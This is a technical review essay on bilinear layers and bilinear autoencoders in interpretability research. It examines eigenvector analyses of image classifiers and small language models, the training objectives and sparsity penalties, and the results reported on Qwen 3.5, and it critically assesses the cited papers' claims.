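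### Eigenvectors of image classifiers

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the decomposition on classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images). Each classifier had a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear output with one direction per class. The researchers computed W for each class, found its eigenvectors and displayed them as images.

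In a model with 512 eigenvalues per digit, only a small fraction were far from zero. For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part. The negative eigenvectors mostly match strokes that would make the image a different digit. Because the projection is squared, an image can activate an eigenvector by matching either its bright or its dark regions, but the two contributions cancel if it matches both. The clothing classifier uses this to detect edges, such as those of the gap between trouser legs.

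Pearce and colleagues report that keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors of models of the same size from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. In models trained without added noise, the eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. Adding moderate noise removed much of this pattern and raised accuracy from 97.6% to 98.1%.

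Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a task with a known answer, taken from a public interpretability challenge. In the task, a network labels an image "true" if it resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. They trained a bilinear model on the task and found one dominant eigenvector, which was the picture. Its eigenvalue was 0.19, while the next positive one was 0.02. The task suits the method unusually well because a squared projection treats a pattern and its negative alike.

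The researchers also used the weights to construct adversarial masks, patterns that make the classifier mistake other digits for a chosen one. Adding an eigenvector directly to an image would be imprecise, because eigenvectors for different digits overlap. They therefore calculated a pattern whose inner product is one with the chosen eigenvector and zero with the others in a set of leading eigenvectors. This took no training and no runs of the model. The masks reduced accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, even in a model trained with noise. For a model trained without noise, a mask confined to rarely used pixels at the image's edge was enough to cause errors. The eigenvectors therefore describe something the classifier relies on, and they reveal faults that ordinary test images would hardly show.

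### A negation circuit in a small language model

A layer in the middle of a language model has no obvious output directions like the ten in a digit classifier, so Pearce and colleagues took directions from SAEs trained on the layer's outputs. They used other SAEs on its inputs to label what the eigenvectors respond to. Their main example, which they say they cherry-picked, comes from a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories.

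One output latent in this model fires on words such as "not" and raises the probability of positive words such as "good" and "safe". The weights show that it depends on the product of two kinds of input latent, those for negation and those that predict negative words, so neither kind has much effect alone. The product x₁x₂ has the two diagonals as eigenvectors, with eigenvalues ½ and −½. An input along one axis activates both eigenvectors equally, so their contributions cancel, while equal inputs along both axes activate only the positive one. The output latent's matrix similarly has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. The corresponding eigenvectors alone predict the latent's value with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on tokens where it is active.

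Across this model and two larger ones with 162 and 335 million parameters, a single eigenvector predicted the values of active latents with an average correlation of about 0.65. For most latents, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75. But these numbers depend heavily on the SAE. When Pearce and colleagues trained a wider SAE on one layer for sixteen times as long, the average correlation for two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the reconstruction error barely changed. The layer's weights stayed the same, so low rank is partly a property of the chosen output directions. In language models, the method still relies on data to choose those directions.

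A singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA, can find directions from the matrices for all outputs together, so researchers don't have to choose them. On MNIST, the leading direction separated digits with a strong vertical stroke (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one, especially 5. The researchers did not find these directions easier to interpret than the digits themselves.

### Stacking bilinear layers

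The eigenvectors describe one layer at a time. A second bilinear layer multiplies quantities that are already quadratic, so L layers give polynomials of degree up to 2ᴸ, and three layers can reach degree eight. Writing out all the coefficients quickly becomes impractical as layers are added.

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) analyse such a stack without writing out the polynomial. Their algorithm first works upwards from the input, changing each layer's coordinates so that its hidden directions are perpendicular and of equal length. The next layer absorbs each change, so the network's output stays the same. The algorithm then works down from the output, calculates how much each hidden direction contributes to the whole network's weights, and discards those that contribute little.

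They tested it on a three-layer network that recognises digits in photographs of house numbers with about 85% accuracy. Removing about 70% of the hidden dimensions did not reduce accuracy. Decomposing each layer separately had given between 83 and 229 effective dimensions at the four points between layers, whereas the new algorithm gave between 2 and 13.

Much of this simplicity arises because about 90% of the weight in the first two layers multiplies an input by a constant, which is a linear operation. The researchers could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels almost as if the earlier layers were linear, and they obtained recognisable digits. It is unclear whether this would work in a network that relies heavily on multiplying inputs together in several layers. The algorithm also needs memory proportional to the cube of the layer width. At Llama 3.1 8B's width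 of 4,096, one array of that size would take about 275 gigabytes in 32-bit precision.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, also use the layer-by-layer calculation to compare two whole networks. They define a cosine similarity between polynomials that equals one only if the two networks compute the same function, up to a positive factor. In one test, they trained a bilinear house-number classifier to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. This worked on 96% of attempts and left accuracy on ordinary images at 81%. The versions from before and after the change differed by only 0.09 when compared by their outputs on ordinary images, but by 0.24 when compared by their weights, and by 0.43 for the part of the weights that determines the score for 9. An SAE trained on ordinary images would have the same weakness as the output comparison,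 because its training data would not include the diamond.

### What bilinear layers cost

Leaving out σ makes a model slightly worse. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on the children's stories and compared their final losses:

| | Bilinear | ReGLU (σ = ReLU) | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

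SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss, but it had no advantage at equal training time because the bilinear layer is faster to compute. More efficient code for SwiGLU might restore the advantage. In Dooms and colleagues' results, the stacked house-number classifiers are 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks at every depth from one to four layers, although they claim equal accuracy.

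These performance gaps are small, but they were measured in small models. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes a replacement activation function to close the gap, and claims that it matches SwiGLU while keeping the interpretable structure of the weights. None of these comparisons shows whether a frontier model could do without SwiGLU.

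### Applying the method to ordinary models

A more serious objection is that the models people most want to understand are not bilinear. Their MLPs have activation functions, their attention heads use a softmax (which turns scores into weights that add up to one), and their normalisation steps divide by the length of a vector. None of these operations is a polynomial. Researchers have tried both converting existing models to bilinear ones and approximating them.

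Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama-1.1B, a SwiGLU model pretrained on three trillion tokens, to use bilinear layers. They replaced σ(z) with z·sigmoid(βz) and gradually lowered β from 1 to 0, where the function becomes z/2 and the layer is bilinear. They lowered β over 120 million tokens of training, then trained the model on another 280 million. The final loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for an unconverted copy given the same training. The converted model therefore gave the correct next token about 5% less probability on average (geometric mean). The gap was still shrinking, and they tried only one schedule. The experiment measured only loss, and a model that predicts nearly as well may still compute its predictions differently from the original.

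*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) leaves the model unchanged and derives formulas for the polynomial that best fits an MLP or GLU whose inputs are normally distributed. A quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. Belrose and Rigg also fitted a linear approximation to the network and removed from each image the ten directions, out of 784, that the approximation uses. The original network's accuracy then fell to about chance, although people could still read the digits.

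The 95% is less surprising given that the best quadratic explains 97% of the variance for a single ReLU neuron whose input has a standard normal distribution. But if the neuron's threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, so that it fires on only 2% of inputs, the best quadratic explains just 35%. A layer with many such neurons would be much harder to approximate. Belrose and Rigg did not test transformers. They consider degree two the practical limit for wide layers, so there is little room to improve a poor quadratic fit by raising the degree.

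Gated layers are closer to bilinear layers than ordinary MLPs are. *Divine Benevolence is an x^2* (2026) points out that a GLU with a ReLU gate is exactly quadratic within each region of input space where the same gates are open, whereas a ReLU MLP is linear within each of its regions. But the GLU's quadratic function changes from region to region, so no single set of eigenvectors describes the whole layer.

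Attention and normalisation need separate solutions. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues replace the softmax with the product of two linear attention patterns, which makes each attention layer a polynomial of degree five. They trained a two-layer transformer of this kind on ordinary text, and cite earlier work claiming that such models perform comparably to standard ones. They acknowledge that their method excludes most state-of-the-art architectures. In the stacked classifiers, Dooms and colleagues use a normalisation that divides all inputs by the same average, so they can absorb it into the weights after training. TensorLens instead rewrites an entire ordinary transformer as one linear operator, according to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026). That operator depends on the input, so one cannot read it from the weights alone.

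These obstacles arise because the model itself has to be polynomial. A bilinear autoencoder avoids them because it is a separate bilinear map, trained on the activations of an unmodified model.

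## How a bilinear autoencoder works

An SAE reconstructs an activation x from a dictionary of directions, while a bilinear autoencoder reconstructs all the pairwise products of x's entries from a dictionary of matrices. Each of the bilinear autoencoder's latents is a quadratic form in x. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) presents the method as a way to find curved features automatically. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, by Dooms and colleagues, changes the method so that it groups directions into multidimensional latents during training.

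### From activations to pairwise products

The method first lifts the activation x by replacing it with the matrix X = xxᵀ, whose entry in row a and column b is xₐx_b. For example, the activation (1, 2) becomes the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). Since xₐx_b equals x_bxₐ, an activation with d entries has d(d + 1)/2 different products, or 524,800 for d = 1,024, the width of the main models in both studies.

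Each latent has a matrix Wᵢ of the same size as X. Its value is

zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx = ⟨Wᵢ, X⟩

where the angle brackets mean that one multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The latent is therefore quadratic in x but linear in X. There is no ReLU and no threshold, so latents can be negative and are rarely exactly zero.

The decoder uses the same matrices as the encoder:

X̂ = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + …

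This decoder works like an SAE's, but with matrices in place of directions. Both studies report that giving the decoder separate weights from the encoder makes almost no difference. Sharing the weights also fixes their scale, because doubling W makes a latent's contribution ⟨W, X⟩W four times as large, and a latent on its own reconstructs best when the squared entries of W add up to one.

An SAE with enough latents could copy its input exactly if nothing forced its code to be sparse. A bilinear autoencoder with 8,192 latents can't copy all 524,800 products, so it has to compress them even without a sparsity penalty. But reconstruction alone doesn't determine the individual latents. If the matrices Wᵢ are unrestricted, the task amounts to PCA in the lifted space. The best solution then fixes only the subspace that the latents span, and rotating the latents within it leaves X̂ unchanged. The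 individual latents therefore depend on the sparsity penalty and the restrictions on Wᵢ.

### Computing the loss without the lifted matrix

The reconstruction error is ‖X̂ − X‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries. Computing it directly would mean building a matrix with about a million entries for every token, and the 8,192 matrices Wᵢ would hold 8.6 billion numbers. Expanding the square avoids both:

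‖X̂ − X‖² = ‖X̂‖² − 2⟨X̂, X⟩ + ‖X‖²

In the middle term, X̂ is the sum of the zᵢWᵢ, and ⟨Wᵢ, X⟩ is zᵢ again, so ⟨X̂, X⟩ is the sum of the zᵢ², or ‖z‖². The first term is the sum of zᵢzⱼ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩ over all pairs of latents. If K is the matrix of the inner products ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩, the error becomes

zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖xxᵀ‖²

where the last term is just ‖x‖⁴. K is called the kernel matrix, and it depends only on the weights, so all the tokens in a batch can share it.

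Computing K does not require the large matrices either. In the 2025 version, each latent is the product of two projections, zᵢ = (lᵢᵀx)(rᵢᵀx), so Wᵢ = lᵢrᵢᵀ and

⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩ = (lᵢᵀlⱼ)(rᵢᵀrⱼ)

Two inner products between vectors of length d replace one inner product between matrices with d² entries. Machine learning researchers have long used this kind of shortcut, called the "kernel trick", to work in spaces whose vectors are too long to write out.

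Dooms and colleagues divide the error by ‖xxᵀ‖², which equals ‖x‖⁴, so that long activations do not dominate the loss. Their published pseudocode divides by ‖x‖² instead, which is correct only if every activation has length one. The 2025 code scales its inputs to that length.

The trick makes training feasible, but computing zᵀKz with k latents still takes about k² multiplications per token. Doubling the number of latents therefore quadruples this part of the computation, whereas it only doubles the computation in an SAE. With 8,192 latents and d = 1,024, zᵀKz takes 67 million multiplications, against 8.4 million for an SAE's decoder that doesn't skip zero latents. Memory is less of a problem, because the program can compute K in blocks and discard each block after use.

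### Squares and cross terms

A less obvious drawback of lifting is that the lift of a sum of concepts is not the sum of their lifts. If x = w₁ + w₂ + w₃, where the wᵢ are perpendicular and have length one, then X contains the three squares wᵢwᵢᵀ and the cross terms for the three pairs. The squares contribute 3 of the 9 units of X's squared size, and the cross terms contribute the other 6. With ten such concepts, the squares contribute only a tenth. A dictionary with one matrix per concept would therefore reconstruct X poorly, even if it contained every concept in the activation.

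Dooms and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a latent has to capture which directions occur together as well as which occur. But if concepts combine freely, the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of concepts, and the code can't stay short. An experiment by Dooms and Gauderis also suggests this. When they kept only the largest latents for each token, they needed more than 500 to reconstruct about as well as their other versions. An activation made of 32 directions, a common setting for TopK SAEs, has 528 squares and pairs. The close match may be a coincidence, but the order of magnitude is as expected.

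X̂ is also not usually the product of a vector with itself, so the autoencoder does not directly give an approximate activation. Researchers often test an SAE by substituting its reconstruction into the language model and measuring how much the predictions worsen. With a bilinear autoencoder, they would first have to extract a vector from X̂, such as its leading eigenvector, and choose its sign.

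### A sparsity penalty that ignores scale

The usual ℓ1 penalty pushes every latent towards zero. Dooms and Gauderis wanted latents that are large on a few tokens compared with the rest, whatever their absolute size. Let u be the list of one latent's values on the n tokens of a batch. Their penalty is the average over latents of

density(u) = (‖u‖₁/‖u‖₂ − 1)/(√n − 1)

where ‖u‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖u‖₂ is the length of u as a vector. The density is 0 if the latent is active on only one token and 1 if it has the same absolute value on all of them. It equals one minus a measure of sparseness that Patrik Hoyer proposed in 2004, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*.

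Suppose a latent has the values (3, 4) on a batch of two tokens. Their ℓ1 norm is 7 and their length is 5, so the ratio is 1.4. Halving both values lowers the ℓ1 norm to 3.5 but leaves the ratio at 1.4, while changing them to (0, 5) lowers the ratio to 1. The penalty falls when a latent's values are concentrated on fewer tokens, but not when they all shrink by the same factor. *DeepHoyer* (2019), which uses the same ratio to remove weights from neural networks, notes that the ℓ1 norm has its only minimum at the origin, whereas the ratio has minima along the axes.

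If a latent has equal values on s of the n tokens and is zero elsewhere, the ratio is √s and the density is roughly √(s/n), not the share of tokens on which the latent is active, s/n. For a latent active on 1% of a batch of 8,192 tokens, the density is about 0.09. Dooms and Gauderis give an upper limit that corresponds to s/n, which is too low by a factor of about ten here.

Dooms and Gauderis write in *Bilinear Autoencoders*, a short web summary of their method, that the penalty "avoids dead features altogether". It does remove the pressure to shrink. The lack of a threshold also helps, because a ReLU latent that is off on every token receives no training signal, while a bilinear latent nearly always receives some. But neither guarantees useful latents. The density is lowest for a latent that fires on a single token per batch, so only the reconstruction error keeps latents from firing extremely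 rarely.

Unlike the ℓ1 penalty of an SAE, the density compares one latent's activations across tokens. It does not directly limit how many latents are active on one token or require any activation to be exactly zero. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) remarks that Hoyer's measure arguably captures skewness more than sparsity, which seems to fit latents that have no threshold.

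In the 2026 version, each latent also has a learned offset bᵢ, and the penalty applies to zᵢ − bᵢ. A latent that equals 5 on most tokens now counts as sparse, with an offset of 5. This suits a latent whose level set zᵢ = bᵢ follows a surface on which many activations lie. However, the reconstruction formula does not include the offset, so a latent with an offset of 5 would still add about 5Wᵢ to nearly every X̂.

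### Ordering and grouping latents

PCA ranks its components, so dropping the last ones loses as little as possible. To get a similar ranking, Dooms and Gauderis add up the reconstruction errors from using only the first latent, the first two, the first three and so on. Calculating each error separately would be very slow with 16,384 latents, but the kernel matrix K makes this unnecessary. With three latents, for example, the first two appear together in two of the three reconstructions, so their entry in K counts twice. In general, the entry for latents i and j counts k + 1 − max(i, j) times, and the sum needs only one extra entry-by-entry multiplication.

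Matryoshka SAEs apply the same idea to a few nested dictionaries, while this loss includes every cutoff, so the first latent has thousands of times as much weight as the last. Dooms and Gauderis think this weighting may be too strong, and their ordered autoencoders do reconstruct worse at a given density.

To find latents that belong together, Dooms and Gauderis insert a matrix D that compresses the 16,384 latent values into 2,048 mixtures before decoding. Latents that are useful together should then share mixtures, and the entries of DᵀD measure how strongly each pair interacts. They raise each latent's row of DᵀD to the fourth power, so that an entry three times as large as another becomes 81 times as large, and look for rows with several large entries of similar size. The ten latents with the largest entries in such a row form a candidate group. Their weighted sum is a single quadratic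 form whose eigenvectors give directions for a plot. This method finds groups from the weights alone, unlike the Ising method of Bhalla and colleagues, but choosing the most interesting plots still took human judgement.

The 2026 version performs the grouping during training. It has 16,384 products of projections and a matrix C that combines them into 8,192 latents:

Wᵢ = Cᵢ₁l₁r₁ᵀ + Cᵢ₂l₂r₂ᵀ + …

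Training gradually sets most entries of C to zero until only 0.1% remain nonzero, an average of about 16 per latent. The limit applies to C as a whole, so some latents can use many products and others only one. Each latent uses the same group of products for every token, but its value varies between tokens.

### Atomic, composite and quadratic latents

Dooms and colleagues describe three versions of the autoencoder, each based on a different assumption about activations. The most general assumption, the quadratic representation hypothesis, is that xxᵀ is a sparse sum of symmetric matrices from a fixed dictionary. The composite and atomic hypotheses restrict those matrices further. Dooms and colleagues use the hypotheses to design dictionaries and do not claim in advance that real activations satisfy them.

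Under the atomic hypothesis, every matrix has the form wwᵀ, so each latent is a squared projection (wᵀx)². The latent exceeds a threshold τ when x lies far enough from the origin along w in either direction. Its receptive field is therefore two opposite half-spaces separated by a slab where the latent is small, while the receptive field of a ReLU latent is a single half-space.

The published code does not quite enforce this form. Each "atomic" latent is a product (lᵀx)(rᵀx) with separately trained l and r, which generally has rank two. Dooms and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it a small composite latent. Training does put some pressure on l and r to align. The matrix lrᵀ is symmetric only if l and r are parallel, and because X is symmetric, any asymmetry that remains in X̂ is error.

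A composite latent is a weighted sum of a few squared projections, so its level sets are ellipsoids or hyperboloids, depending on the signs of the weights. The latent depends only on those projections, so in the full activation space each ellipsoid extends into a cylinder. A difference of two squares, such as (w₁ᵀx)² − (w₂ᵀx)², can detect one concept in the absence of another.

Dooms and colleagues also say that the sum of two squares detects w₁ and w₂ together, but this is true only if neither concept can be strong enough to pass the threshold alone. For example, projections of 2 and 0 give a sum of 4, while projections of 1 and 1 give only 2. The product (w₁ᵀx)(w₂ᵀx) is a better detector for the combination because it is zero whenever either projection is zero. It is also a composite latent, with one positive and one negative eigenvalue, like the latent for negated words in the children's-story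 model of Pearce and colleagues.

Quadratic latents place no limit on the entries of C, so a single latent can depend on every dimension of the activation. This allows the best reconstruction but rules out plotting, the main aid to interpretation, when a latent depends equally on a thousand directions. The composite version, which was tested on Qwen 3.5, is meant as a compromise between reconstruction and interpretability.

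### How a quadratic latent stores a circle

Bilinear autoencoders are supposed to represent a circle with a single latent, and it is possible to check exactly what this latent stores. Let x = (cos θ, sin θ), a point on a circle of radius one. The lifted matrix X has the rows (cos²θ, cos θ sin θ) and (cos θ sin θ, sin²θ), and its squared size ‖X‖² is 1. Take a single latent with W = I/√2, where I is the identity matrix and the factor 1/√2 gives W a size of one. Its value is

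z = (cos²θ + sin²θ)/√2 = 1/√2

for every θ. The reconstruction is zW = I/2, which is also the same everywhere. With one latent of size one, K is 1, so the error is z² − 2z² + 1 = 1/2. The latent accounts for half the squared size of X.

This is the best a single latent can do if the points are spread evenly around the circle, so the training objective favors it. Its value is the squared length of the part of x that lies in the plane, divided by √2, so it contains no information about θ. For an activation from a language model, the value would indicate that a concept such as a day of the week is present, but not which day.

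The code does not determine the day, but we can recover it from the activation x and the dictionary by projecting x onto the eigenvectors of W. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane work, so the projections are cos θ and sin θ up to a rotation or reflection.

A code that reconstructs X exactly needs two more latents. Let W₂ have the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), and W₃ the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), both divided by √2. The three values are then

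1/√2, cos 2θ/√2 and sin 2θ/√2

The three matrices are orthogonal and have norm 1, so K is the identity and the error is 1 − ‖z‖² = 0. An SAE also needs at least three atoms to reconstruct this circle exactly, so the bilinear autoencoder does not reduce the number of latents required.

The two new latents depend on 2θ instead of θ, which changes the order of the days. On a weekday ring centred on the origin, Thursday and Friday are the days farthest from Monday. Doubling the angles makes them Monday's closest neighbours in the code. The code also gives exactly opposite points the same values.

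For points spread evenly over a sphere in r dimensions, a single latent leaves an error of 1 − 1/r, and exact reconstruction takes r(r + 1)/2 latents. For an ordinary sphere (r = 3), the error with one latent is 2/3, and exact reconstruction takes six.

Dooms and colleagues claim that one composite latent can achieve "compact subspace capture" of a manifold, where an SAE needs several atoms. The latent's matrix does identify the subspace, but a single latent for a circle doesn't meet the standard of Bhalla and colleagues, who defined capture by how accurately a fixed set of latents reconstructs the points. The eigenvectors of the matrix span the circle's plane, so a researcher can plot the activations in it directly. An SAE with two atoms for the plane would not record that they belong together, so the researcher would first have to search for them.

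### Are squared latents more selective?

Dooms and colleagues also argue that squared latents are naturally sparse. They consider an activation x that is equally likely to point in any direction and has length one, and a fixed direction w, also of length one. Their theorem compares how often the squared projection and the projection itself exceed the same threshold τ, a number between 0 and 1:

P((wᵀx)² > τ)/P(wᵀx > τ) is proportional to e^(−dτ(1 − τ)/2)

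For τ = 1/2 and d = 1,024, this is about 10⁻⁵⁶. They conclude that the receptive fields of squared latents shrink exponentially faster with dimension.

The comparison sets a stricter condition for the square. For (wᵀx)² to exceed 0.5, the projection must exceed 0.71 or be below −0.71, while the linear latent only has to exceed 0.5. Typical projections in 1,024 dimensions are about 0.03, so both events are fantastically rare, and the higher threshold makes a huge difference. (The normal approximation in the proof is also inaccurate so far from the average. The exact ratio would be about 10⁻⁹⁰.)

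If the thresholds match, the effect disappears. The condition (wᵀx)² > τ² holds exactly when wᵀx is above τ or below −τ, and for directions chosen at random these two events are equally likely. The ratio is therefore

P((wᵀx)² > τ²)/P(wᵀx > τ) = 2

in any number of dimensions. The squared latent has a receptive field twice as large as the linear one. Anyone who wants a more selective linear latent can simply raise its threshold, and bilinear autoencoders do not have thresholds in the first place.

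Squaring makes large values stand out more from small ones, which is a weaker kind of selectivity. If projections follow a normal distribution, their Hoyer density over a large batch is about 0.80, while that of their squares is 0.58. The product of two independent projections has a density of 0.64. Dooms and Gauderis's latents had a density of about 0.6 without a sparsity penalty. Lower densities come from training, but products of random projections would give roughly 0.6, so that density is not evidence that a latent represents a concept.

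### Opposite activations

A bilinear autoencoder gives x and −x the same code because (−x)(−x)ᵀ = xxᵀ. Dooms and colleagues describe this as useful when opposite directions represent the same concept, which an SAE needs two latents to capture.

SAEs do use latents in this way. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents that fired on over 30% of tokens had a partner with nearly opposite encoder weights and atom. When they removed the subspace of the frequent latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, few frequent latents formed, so the pairs seem to reflect something in the model. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the same pattern for data consisting of a single number. The best SAE with nonnegative latents uses one latent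 if the number is rarely active and two opposed latents if it is often active, whereas a single squared latent would cover both positive and negative values.

However, a linear latent that can be negative also removes the need for paired latents, because it covers the whole line, and it keeps the sign that squaring discards. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) trains an SAE that keeps the k latents with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative, and reports better reconstruction than with TopK across four language models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports worse reconstruction than with TopK in both models it covers and suggests that differences in training may be responsible, so the benefit is uncertain.

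The sign of a latent often carries information. One latent found by Zhu and colleagues is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences, and squaring it would remove this distinction. Sun and colleagues found that the active member of some pairs switches when the topic of a text changes. In one passage, one member seemed to track facts about a casino and the other the search for a buyer. Steering towards either member often moved the model's continuation towards the matching topic, so the model appears to use the information in the sign.

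The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues contain pairs of different features that point in opposite directions. Such pairs are harmful for a squared latent, which would respond to both features without distinguishing them. Dooms and colleagues, however, cite these networks for the case in which both ends of a direction represent one concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an SAE, trained on a similar toy model, that had one atom almost exactly along the line shared by two opposed features. The atom's latent fired on every sample of one feature and on none of the other, so an SAE that learns only one atom for such a pair misses a feature.

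Composite latents can recover much of this information if activations have a component that hardly changes. Suppose every activation contains the same vector m, and the activation x is m + w for "man" and m − w for "woman", where m and w are perpendicular unit vectors. Then (wᵀx)² is 1 for both words, but the product (mᵀx)(wᵀx) is +1 for "man" and −1 for "woman". The lifted matrix loses only the sign of the activation as a whole and keeps the sign of each component relative to the others, so Dooms and colleagues overstate the loss when they say that signed structure is inaccessible to the decoder.

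A constant component also supplies the linear terms that a quadratic form otherwise lacks. With it, a composite latent can describe a circle whose centre is displaced within its plane, and the full code can distinguish opposite points on a ring. Subtracting the average activation before training, as is common before PCA, removes the component that would best preserve this sign information.

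## What bilinear autoencoders found in Qwen 3.5

Dooms and colleagues tested all three versions of the bilinear autoencoder on Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base, a small open language model whose activations have 1,024 dimensions. They ran the model on text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each autoencoder trains in about 15 minutes on a gaming graphics card, so they could cover every second layer of the model.

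The paper gives the amount of training text as about 8 million tokens, but the batch size and number of steps it lists multiply to about 17 million. Both figures are much smaller than the 500 million tokens Bhalla and colleagues used for their SAEs.

### Reconstruction with and without composition

Across the layers, the quadratic version consistently had the lowest reconstruction error, the composite version the second lowest, and the atomic version the highest.

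This order follows partly from how the autoencoders are defined. A composite autoencoder is a quadratic one with most of its mixing weights set to zero, so a well-trained quadratic autoencoder should never do worse. It is unclear whether the composite version had a similar built-in advantage over the atomic one. Dooms and colleagues list 8,192 latents and 16,384 products for every version, which cannot be right for the atomic version, where each latent is a single product. If the atomic version had 8,192 latents, the composite version had twice as many products to work with, and its better result would be unsurprising. If the atomic version had 16,384, the composite version did better with half as many latents, which would be more impressive.

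Dooms and Gauderis had found better evidence for composition in an earlier model, Qwen3-0.6B. Their mixed autoencoder, which compresses its latents into mixtures before decoding, reconstructed better than the plain version at every layer except the first few, even though its decoder received an eighth as many numbers. The mixing matrix adds trainable weights, but the plain version isn't a special case of the mixed one, so the extra weights didn't guarantee better reconstruction.

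Dooms and colleagues take the gap between the composite and quadratic versions as evidence that the manifolds of meaningful concepts extend through many more directions than their intrinsic dimension requires, as the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku does. But the gap could also come from cross terms between unrelated concepts. A latent with unlimited rank can cover many common pairs of concepts at once, which lowers the error even if none of the concepts is curved.

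### The comparison with a TopK SAE

The baseline was a TopK SAE with 32 active latents per token. Its error is the distance between x and x̂, while a bilinear autoencoder's error concerns the lifted matrix xxᵀ, so Dooms and colleagues converted one into the other. For an activation of length one, let s = ‖x − x̂‖² be the SAE's error. The squared distance between xxᵀ and x̂x̂ᵀ is then exactly

S = ½(1 − ‖x̂‖²)² + s(1 + ‖x̂‖²) − ½s²

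If x̂ also has a length of about one and s is small, S is approximately 2s because x appears twice in the product xxᵀ. For example, when s = 0.2 and ‖x̂‖ = 1, S is 0.38.

Dooms and colleagues report that, after this conversion, the bilinear autoencoders reconstructed better than the SAE at most layers and in most versions. The conversion is correct, but the comparison still favours the bilinear autoencoders in two ways. They were trained to minimise S, whereas the SAE was trained to minimise s. They also use much longer codes. The SAE describes a token by 32 latent values, while a bilinear autoencoder has no threshold and passes all 8,192 values to the decoder, eight times as many as the activation contains.

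Many of those values are close to zero, so 8,192 overstates the difference. We can estimate how many matter from the 2025 version, in which Dooms and Gauderis lowered the average density of their latents from 0.6 to 0.2 without increasing the reconstruction error. A latent that is equally strong on 4% of tokens and zero on the rest has a density of about 0.2. If all 16,384 latents behaved like this, about 650 would be active on a typical token. This agrees with their experiment, where they kept only the largest latents for each token and needed more than 500. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that the codes differ in length by a factor of ten or more, so the lower error is not evidence that quadratic latents describe activations more efficiently.

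This problem also affects the comparison among the three bilinear versions, though less severely. They all use the same penalty weight by default, but this does not ensure that their latents are equally sparse.

### How many directions a latent uses

Dooms and colleagues examined the eigenvalues of the latents' matrices at layer 18 to find out how many dimensions the latents need. Five dimensions were enough to describe most composite latents well, and many needed fewer, but there was a long tail of more complicated ones. The quadratic autoencoder's latents consistently had high rank, and most had full rank.

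The second result is probably weak evidence about the model's concepts. Training can mix latents unless something prevents it, and a mixture of many low-rank matrices generally has high rank. Dooms and colleagues similarly conclude that low-rank structure does not emerge unless the design requires it.

The result for composite latents is more informative. They combine 16 products on average, and each product can contribute two directions, so the limit on mixing weights alone would allow ranks of about 30. Most latents have ranks far below this, which suggests that a few directions do go together. However, the limit applies to the whole mixing matrix, so the low ranks could also arise if training gave most latents a few products and a minority a great many.

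Dooms and colleagues conclude that multidimensional geometry is highly prevalent in language models, but a latent can have a rank above one without representing a multidimensional concept. If activations share a constant component, a rank-two latent can measure signed position along a single direction. Two unrelated concepts can also share a latent. Dooms and Gauderis show a latent that responds at one end to words such as "world", "global" and "international", and at the other to "believe", "think" and "feel". They suspect that the two groups merely occupy a similar subspace. Engels and colleagues would call such a latent a mixture of simpler features. Neither Dooms study computes an irreducibility score, so we cannot tell from the ranks how many of these latents represent a single multidimensional concept.

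### Four latents from the viewer

Dooms and colleagues published an interactive viewer of all 8,192 latents from a composite autoencoder at layer 18, trained on about 64 million tokens. For each latent, the viewer plots activations along the three eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value and shows the text around the tokens where the latent is strongest. Dooms and colleagues describe four recurring patterns.

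The simplest structure is a line or cone, as in latent 6885, which responds to specific years. An ordinary SAE latent could describe much of this structure. In other latents, the points form separate clusters. Latent 1972, which responds to references to the USA, has a small cluster for each token in "U.S.". An SAE could represent each cluster with its own latent, but its dictionary would not show that the clusters belong together.

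Latent 2753 shows interpolation, in which one concept lies between others. It places occurrences of "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol, all common addictions. This comes closest to the usual idea of a manifold, because intermediate positions seem to have intermediate meanings.

In the last pattern, the latent is positive for one group of tokens and negative for a related group. For example, latent 3021 separates "in" before a time from "in" before a place. The language model computes this activation without access to the next word, so the latent presumably reflects the model's prediction of what follows.

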